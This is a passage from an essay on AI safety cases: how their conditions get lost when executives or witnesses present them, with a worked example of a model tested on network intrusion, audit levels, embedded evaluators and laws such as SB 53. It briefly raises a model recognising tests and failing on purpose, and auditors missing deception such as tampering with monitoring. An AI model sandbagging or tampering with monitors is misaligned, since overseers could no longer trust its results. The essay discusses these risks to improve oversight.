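*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) addresses the related problem of linking a safety case to the engineering files behind it. GSN and CAE diagrams refer to those files by name, so an author gets no warning when a file changes. The paper cites research in which practitioners tracked such changes mostly by hand, sometimes without any record of which evidence belonged to which claim. Wei and colleagues' tool stores the links in a form that software can check and identifies the parts of a case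 that a changed file affects. If M's case worked this way, the software would flag the second assumption in the register when a new entry appeared on the customers' list of tools.

Wei and colleagues designed the tool and demonstrated it on a single underwater vehicle. It links the argument to the evidence, and a company would have to extend those links to briefings and testimony. The extra work seems manageable for a short document. A two-page briefing might contain 40 factual sentences, and at three minutes each, linking them would take two hours. Somebody would still have to compare each sentence with its source, because a sentence can misstate the claim it links to.

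When a company removes material, it can mark where it was and explain its role in the argument. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, partly provide for this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. The work will take four months, so it's too early to know how well these terms protect readers.

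For M, a mark might read: "We removed the names of the twelve real networks. The safety case depends on the comparison with them. An outside reviewer has seen the names." A presenter could repeat this at a hearing without revealing anything confidential. The company does give up a little secrecy, because readers learn that the comparison exists and how much depends on it.

### What OpenAI wants its teams to record

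Under its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, outlines the operational part. It includes approvals by senior leaders, audits, an account of the remaining risks, and dissents from a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and try to explain why. After an incident, OpenAI wants a root cause, a postmortem and public disclosure. The Indian Express adds that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of its agents' work in storage that nobody can edit.

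Someone who inherits a case could use the dissents as a first list of defeaters, and an unaltered transcript to check a claim after the person who made it has left. thezvi worries about the "enumeration pattern" in the account of remaining risks, presumably because readers can mistake a list of known risks for a complete one. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

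*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI wants several senior leaders to review the safety case, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the training run. Under OpenAI's proposal, the research leaders in charge of the run should answer for the safety case, and the company should take this into account in their performance reviews. The case would then have an owner who knows the run well but also has a reason to want it to continue, so a lot depends on whether the other leaders use their vetoes.

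Neither thezvi's outline nor IT之家's account mentions who should draft the case, who should explain it to outsiders, or who should prepare that person. The owner might make a good witness, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer was the one who appeared at the Australian hearing. A contribution statement would be an easy improvement. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper includes one that lists who wrote each section, and with a similar list a presenter would at least know whom to call.

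A safety case for a training run also can't replace one for a product. In November OpenAI said that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers, and that it relies on different protections at each stage. A presenter who uses the training case to defend a released product may cite a protection that the product's safety doesn't depend on.

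### The case for M, repaired

With these records, M's author could give a presenter the following briefing, which takes about a minute to read aloud.

> We tested whether M could break into a computer network by itself over several days. It made 40 attempts on practice networks and failed every time. If the attempts were independent, its success rate is probably below about 7%, but we don't claim that it could never succeed. The result applies to customers who use M through our own interface, with the tools we tested and no further training. It depends most on our judgement that the practice networks are no harder to break into than real ones. Two of our engineers checked this against twelve real networks. We haven't ruled out that M recognised the tests and failed on purpose, and our head of safety accepted that risk in writing. We will stop relying on this result after six months, or sooner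 if a customer gets new tools or anyone trains M further.

The word "cannot" has gone from the claim. Three hostile questions show how far the presenter can get with the records behind the briefing.

| Question | An answer the record supports | Where she finds it |
|---|---|---|
| "You only tested eight networks, didn't you?" | "Yes, with five attempts at each. If attempts on the same network always end the same way, we have eight results and not 40, and the limit rises from about 7% to about 31%. We didn't check that." | Assumption register |
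| "Could a skilled criminal break in faster with M's help?" | "This case can't tell you, because it covers only M working alone. We have a separate case about help for human attackers, and I can send it to you." | Statement of purpose |
| "One of your customers connected M to a new scanning tool last month. Is it still safe?" | "We can't claim that for this customer. We never tested that tool, so the case stopped applying when they connected it. I'll find out what we've done about it since." | Expiry conditions |

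A new scanning tool seemed to need the author's judgement, because somebody had to decide whether it was similar enough to the tools in the test. The expiry condition replaces that judgement with a simple rule that the presenter can apply without the author. However, some harmless tools will also end the case, and somebody will have to run the tests again.

The second answer works only if the other case exists. If it doesn't, the statement of purpose should say so, and the presenter would have to tell the committee that nobody has assessed the risk. None of the three answers is as reassuring as "M cannot break into networks", so an executive who sees the briefing before the hearing may want to put that claim back.

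### Whether anybody would read all this

One objection to adding documents is that busy people won't read them. The Nimrod's independent adviser endorsed reports that none of its staff had read, and Haddon-Cave wanted later safety cases to be shorter.

A company can partly answer this by writing in layers. A committee member gets the one-paragraph briefing. The presenter also gets the register, the defeaters and the expiry conditions, which for M would fill three or four pages. An auditor gets the full case and follows the links, and the test logs stay in storage until an investigator needs them. Nobody has to read everything, and conditions left out of the briefing are still available in the longer layers. This seems sensible, but each layer is also a derived document that can lose something. If the register changes and nobody updates the briefing, the committee gets the old version.

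In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) raises a deeper objection that layers don't resolve. He criticises the proposal that AI companies should halt development whenever outside auditors find their safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects safety cases to be confusing and to rest on "unprincipled judgements". Since companies are also under great pressure to continue, he thinks they will probably carry on as before, "now with a stamp of approval". He supports risk assessment, but doesn't think the current methods are mature enough for deciding when to stop.

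If Westover is right, better records could do some harm, because a tidy register makes a weak argument look rigorous. Records can't supply a method that doesn't exist, but they can make it harder to hide where the case rests on judgement alone. It would be difficult to use M's register as a stamp of approval while it has "Nothing" in the column for checks, or to call the case complete while the list of defeaters has an open entry that would overturn it.

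This depends on authors filling in the records honestly, and they won't always have time to complete them all. An author with only one day should probably spend it on the assumptions and the open defeaters, because a presenter can't work out what was left unchecked, though she can often infer the purpose of a case from the decision it accompanied.

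## Review, rehearsal and legal duties of those who present a case

A presenter could read out the one-minute briefing on model M perfectly and still be unable to answer the first follow-up question. The records behind the briefing help her only if she has understood them, and the company can check whether she has before she faces a committee. Most of the checks take little effort and are fairly obvious, but hardly anybody has measured how well they work.

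### Preparing a presenter

An author can sign off on every document derived from a safety case, confirming in writing that it claims no more than the case supports. M's author would probably have objected when the executive changed "failed all 40 attempts" to "was unable". Checking a two-page briefing might take her half an hour.

Evidence from science press releases suggests that an author's approval is a fairly weak safeguard. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the journal articles behind them. About 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the articles, although scientists usually approve such releases before they go out. The study didn't compare approved releases with unapproved ones, so the scientists may have prevented worse exaggeration. An author also finds it hard to notice a missing condition that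 she already knows, a problem called the curse of knowledge. She might do better if she had to write down, sentence by sentence, the condition each claim depends on.

The presenter can also explain the case back to its author in her own words, without notes. The author then asks a question that the briefing doesn't answer, such as what the presenter would say if a newspaper reported that M had broken into a small firm's network overnight. A presenter who has only memorised the briefing might insist that the report must be wrong, but one who has understood the case would be worried and would want to know which tools M had. The argument depends on the practice networks being no harder to break into than real ones, and this real one seems to have been easier.

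The closest thing to a test of explaining back is a study of nine hospitals that introduced I-PASS, a handover programme in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points. Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% after the programme was introduced. It also included training and a standard format for handovers, so the effect of the repetition alone is unknown. Repeating a patient's details is also easier than reproducing an argument, which a presenter has to do.

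In a rehearsal, colleagues who didn't write the briefing play a hostile committee. If the presenter would get one in ten of the committee's possible questions badly wrong, ten practice questions chosen at random would have a 65% chance of exposing at least one bad answer (1 − 0.9^10), and thirty would have a 96% chance. An hour of questioning is therefore much more useful than a quick run-through.

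Rehearsal can also make a presenter more fluent without making her more accurate. If her colleagues criticize her for hesitating, she'll hesitate less, even when she has good reason to hesitate. They should score a confident wrong answer much lower than an admission that she doesn't know. They should also ask what their questions have missed. Cruise's staff had prepared for the questions they expected, which didn't help officials who didn't know there was anything to ask. No published experiment seems to have tested rehearsal for people who present safety cases.

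Preparation can't cover every new question, but an author at the hearing can help with the ones it misses. The presenter can explain the company's decision and pass technical questions to the person who ran the tests. Companies may object because the author might admit to a doubt, which is a bad reason. A better reason is that a researcher who isn't used to hearings might speculate. The author may also have left the company. Nobody seems to have compared hearings with and without authors, but the benefit is more plausible than that of the other practices because the author's knowledge doesn't have to pass through the presenter.

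When neither the presenter nor anyone beside her knows the answer, she should say "I will find out". Suppose a senator asks whether any of the twelve real networks in M's comparison belonged to a hospital. Somebody has the list and can check it in five minutes, so she doesn't need to guess. She should say who will answer and by when, and the company should publish the answer, so that the phrase doesn't become a polite way to avoid a question. The written answer is another derived document, so an author has to check it too.

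### The intelligent customer

British nuclear companies have long had to defend safety cases that other people partly wrote. The company that holds a nuclear site's licence, called the licensee, often pays contractors to do much of the analysis. The Office for Nuclear Regulation still expects the licensee to own the safety case, and wants the owners to be people with direct responsibility for safety. It also expects the licensee to be an "intelligent customer", which means its own staff must know what work they need and why, specify it, supervise the contractor and review the result technically before accepting it.

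The ministry team responsible for the Nimrod was not an intelligent customer in this sense. It accepted BAE's reports without reading them carefully, so it didn't ask about the open hazards.

AI developers mostly write their own safety cases, but this doesn't automatically meet the nuclear standard. The people who decide on a release or defend it in public are often in the customer's position, because their research team supplies a case that they couldn't have written. The executive who approves M's release should be able to explain, without calling the author, why the comparison with real networks matters more than the count of 40 failures. If she can't, she has accepted the case on trust, as the ministry did.

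The regulator's idea concerns an organisation's abilities, so a developer wouldn't have to teach every witness the whole case. It would need a few people who didn't write the case but understand it well enough to challenge it, and they could run the rehearsals. The standard applies most directly to work from outside the company. If a developer cites an outside evaluator's result, someone on its staff should know how the evaluator got it and what would make it wrong. The same should apply to any part of a case that a language model drafted, since there may be no human author to ask.

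AI developers would find some of this hard to copy. A nuclear plant can run for decades, which gives staff time to learn its case, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. A nuclear licensee also answers to a regulator that can withhold permission, so it has a strong reason to employ people who can explain the case. The requirement itself comes from regulators' experience. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare in Britain to test whether licensees that understand their cases have fewer of them.

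### What an auditor may see and whom it may question

If a company lets an auditor question its staff, the auditor can find out whether anyone there understands the safety case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor can examine more material and question more people.

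| Level | What the auditor may see | Whom it may question | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited, usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model, which it can send prompts to, and a little internal information about that model | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Gaps between documents and real practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate, at least months | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, samples of training and test logs | Staff in safety, security, policy and product | Problems in whatever it didn't sample; long-running concealment |
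| 3: high, several years | The insides of all models, training data, continuing access to internal messages about safety | Everyone relevant | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high, continuous | All of this, plus records that reveal tampering and short-notice visits to sites | Staff at short notice, by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

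At level 1, the auditor relies largely on what the company tells it. If M's safety case omitted the fact that the 40 attempts covered only eight networks, a level 1 auditor might never learn of it. At level 2, the auditor checks most or all of the safety case and relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself.

Level 2 also lets the auditor interview policy staff, who often become the presenters. The auditor could ask M's author and the head of policy the same five questions and compare their answers. This would be a small version of the experiment that nobody has run, and it might take an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues don't propose this comparison, but they do want auditors to know who produced a document and what incentives the writers had, because this affects how far to trust the document.

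An audit report's conditions can also get lost when someone else presents its findings. In an example of a level 1 conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, an auditor spent three weeks sending prompts to a system and "found no evidence" that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A witness could easily turn this into "independent auditors found our model safe". Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope and assurance level, and conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

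A safety case's conclusion can become outdated within days. Brundage and colleagues warn about configuration drift, where an auditor tests one setup and the company then runs another. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. A presenter who said "the British government tested our safeguards" would be right, but her listeners would probably assume it had tested the safeguards their constituents now rely on.

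The paper estimates that a level 1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, "with very high uncertainty". It recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, the team thought level 2 would be practical by mid-2026 and level 3 possibly by early 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect some of the work, so the recommendation to buy more auditing calls for more caution than the descriptions of what each level can miss.

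### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within the company, examine its models and safety practices. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". On 29 September, leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

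That week, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such access was necessary. Its main example was the Hugging Face attack, which arose well before any model was ready for release, so tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. In effect, they would review the safety case while working near the team that wrote it.

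The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the findings. On 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text and would redact confidential information.

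Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic could have the right to approve its business partner's reports. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

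OpenAI published its arrangements on 16 November. The table follows the descriptions that thezvi quotes and summarises.

| Assessor | What it may see | Staff it may question | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Researchers "who can provide context" | Two reports, subject to redaction |
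| METR | Versions of one model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with transcripts and monitoring records | None mentioned | Nothing specified |
| Transluce (six weeks) | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety case documentation | Researchers "who can provide context" | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | None mentioned | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

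Apollo has access to selected employees as well as selected models. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may question, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the station that employees "help you find your blind spots" and objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat.

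OpenAI may well have chosen the people who know most, but Apollo can't easily tell. By contrast, when METR checked Anthropic's written answers in 2025, Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately.

OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Its point about standards is fair, and the critics are asking for a lot on the scale used by Brundage and colleagues. Access to internal messages belongs to level 3, which the paper described as out of reach in January. Apollo's pilot looks closer to level 2, except that a level 2 auditor could interview staff across several departments. The critics' stronger complaint is that the access falls short of what Altman promised, because an employee can read the company chat and talk to anyone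 they like.

None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, as thezvi notes. Transluce plans to look at how test results affect release decisions, but only in 2027, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

Apollo needs OpenAI's formal attestation to publish anything it knows only from an employee. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also adds a step where details can be lost. An engineer might say, "We stopped at 40 attempts because we ran out of time," while the formal statement reads, "The team considered 40 attempts sufficient for the decision." Both could be true, but only the engineer's account gives a reviewer a reason to ask for more tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the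 agreement. Apollo could use that right to report that a statement left something out, if it can do so without revealing the confidential part.

Fear could restrict the conversations further. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and he is involved in the dispute, so his report of their fear isn't strong evidence. But employees could become more careful about what they tell an assessor even without knowing who is right.

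Evaluators also need enough time. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An unprepared witness's testimony could have all four faults. An investigator who reads an agent's summary instead of the transcripts is relying on the agent much as they would on a presenter, and should check a random sample of the transcripts.

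### What the law requires

The law affects handoffs when it obliges a company to write down its reasoning or punishes it for getting the account wrong. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write down their reasoning in a Safety and Security Model Report and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to go ahead.

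Those requirements cover much of what a presenter needs. A signatory couldn't properly describe M by reporting only that it failed 40 attempts. The signatory would also have to say that the justification would no longer hold after new tools or further training. The Code also asks signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing risks, but it doesn't appear to require whoever answers the AI Office's questions to have understood the report.

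California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

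The duty falls on the company, so a witness who gets M's case wrong isn't personally liable under this rule. It's uncertain how a court would judge whether her statement was reasonable. A company that could produce the author's sign-off and rehearsal notes would presumably be in a better position than one that gave the witness the slides the night before. ITPro doesn't name the law behind California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, so the suit may not answer the question.

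Under SB 53, a developer may also redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it has to publish. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A presenter who works for the company and inherits a case in 2030 should therefore be able to find what it cut from a 2026 document.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 forbade knowingly misleading omissions as well as false statements, so it would have covered a case like Cruise's. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow California's model more closely.

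AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a public registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits could matter more to presenters than any of the bans on false statements, because someone has to explain the case to the auditor every year, even after its author has left.

### Who answers for OpenAI's reports

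OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the Californian and European duties between two OpenAI companies. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the European code, and its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. They are a clear example of people who need to be intelligent customers, because the models they oversee come mostly from researchers elsewhere in the group.

OpenAI's framework is more specific about who may change it than about who must explain a Model Report. Those who can propose changes include the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. Important changes go to the Irish board and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the company publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The framework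 does not assign anyone to check that whoever presents a Model Report has understood it.

For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, which further training or new uses of the model could cause. Every six months, it also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, but it won't consider one necessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a document that will soon be out of date, but someone who has to answer questions about the older model in the meantime may be relying on an unrevised report.

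Somebody who knows what a decision was based on has to notice when that basis changes. In M's case, an engineer who gives customers a new scanning tool may not know that the safety case depends on the old list of tools. The legal department would know that a material change requires an update, but might not recognise this as one. The assumption register would link the engineer's change to the duty to update, provided that the engineer's team had a copy and somebody had told them why it mattered.

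### Whether liability makes presenters more accurate

Liability for misleading statements gives a company a reason to prepare its presenters. An executive who knows that an exaggeration could cost a million dollars and do even more harm through embarrassment may make time for the rehearsal. Legal review can also catch errors that everyone else has missed. For example, a lawyer helps M's author by asking whether the company can prove a claim that uses the word "cannot".

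But lawyers also worry about a company's admissions, such as a list of open defeaters. The company could describe its result for M in at least three ways.

| What the company says | Legal risk | Value to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| "M cannot break into networks." | High, because one intrusion would prove it false | Low |
| "Our testing found no evidence that M can carry out such an intrusion." | Low | Low, because the testing could have been 4 attempts or 4,000 |
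| "M failed all 40 attempts, but we haven't ruled out that it failed on purpose." | Low as a misstatement, but an opponent could quote the admission after an accident | High |

A ban on false statements mostly moves companies from the first sentence to the second, which is an improvement because the second is true. Whether it moves them on to the third depends on how courts treat omissions. If courts consider a statement misleading when it leaves out a known doubt, a careful lawyer will want the doubt included. If they punish only false sentences, she will want it left out, and may advise the researchers not to write it down at all. Nobody could then pass it on to a presenter or an auditor.

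Liability can also lead developers to state too many doubts. Since 1995, American securities law has protected companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful cautionary statements. Critics have long complained that companies respond with pages of standard warnings that investors don't read. An AI developer could do the same with sentences like "test conditions may differ from real-world use", which is true of every test. The one warning that matters for M, that it may have failed on purpose, would be hard to find among thirty of these.

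No study seems to have measured which effect is stronger for AI companies, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The Cruise case is some evidence that omissions can be punished, since prosecutors treated a report that left out the dragging as false. It is weaker evidence that leaving out doubts can be punished, because more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, whereas whether M failed on purpose is a judgement about something nobody observed.

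Laws that require particular content seem more promising than bans alone. If the EU Code requires a report to include the conditions under which a justification would fail, a lawyer can't delete them, although she can make them vague. Under the Code, the company also sends the full report to a regulator but doesn't have to publish all of it, so it risks less by admitting a doubt. However, a legislature or the public may still get only the second sentence.

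Lawmakers could also protect written doubts directly. For instance, they could prevent a plaintiff from using an entry in a list of defeaters as proof of negligence if the company had recorded how it responded. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided it doesn't leave a gap in liability. Protection for a company's own notes would need a similar condition. Otherwise a company could list a serious danger, write "accepted" beside it and be safer in court than a competitor that had never noticed the danger.

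A company can decide now who edits the briefing last. If the author signs it on Monday and the legal department revises it on Tuesday, her signature is on a text she hasn't seen. The lawyers should edit first and the author second. If she thinks a cut has made the briefing misleading, she and the lawyers should take the disagreement to whoever approved the release.
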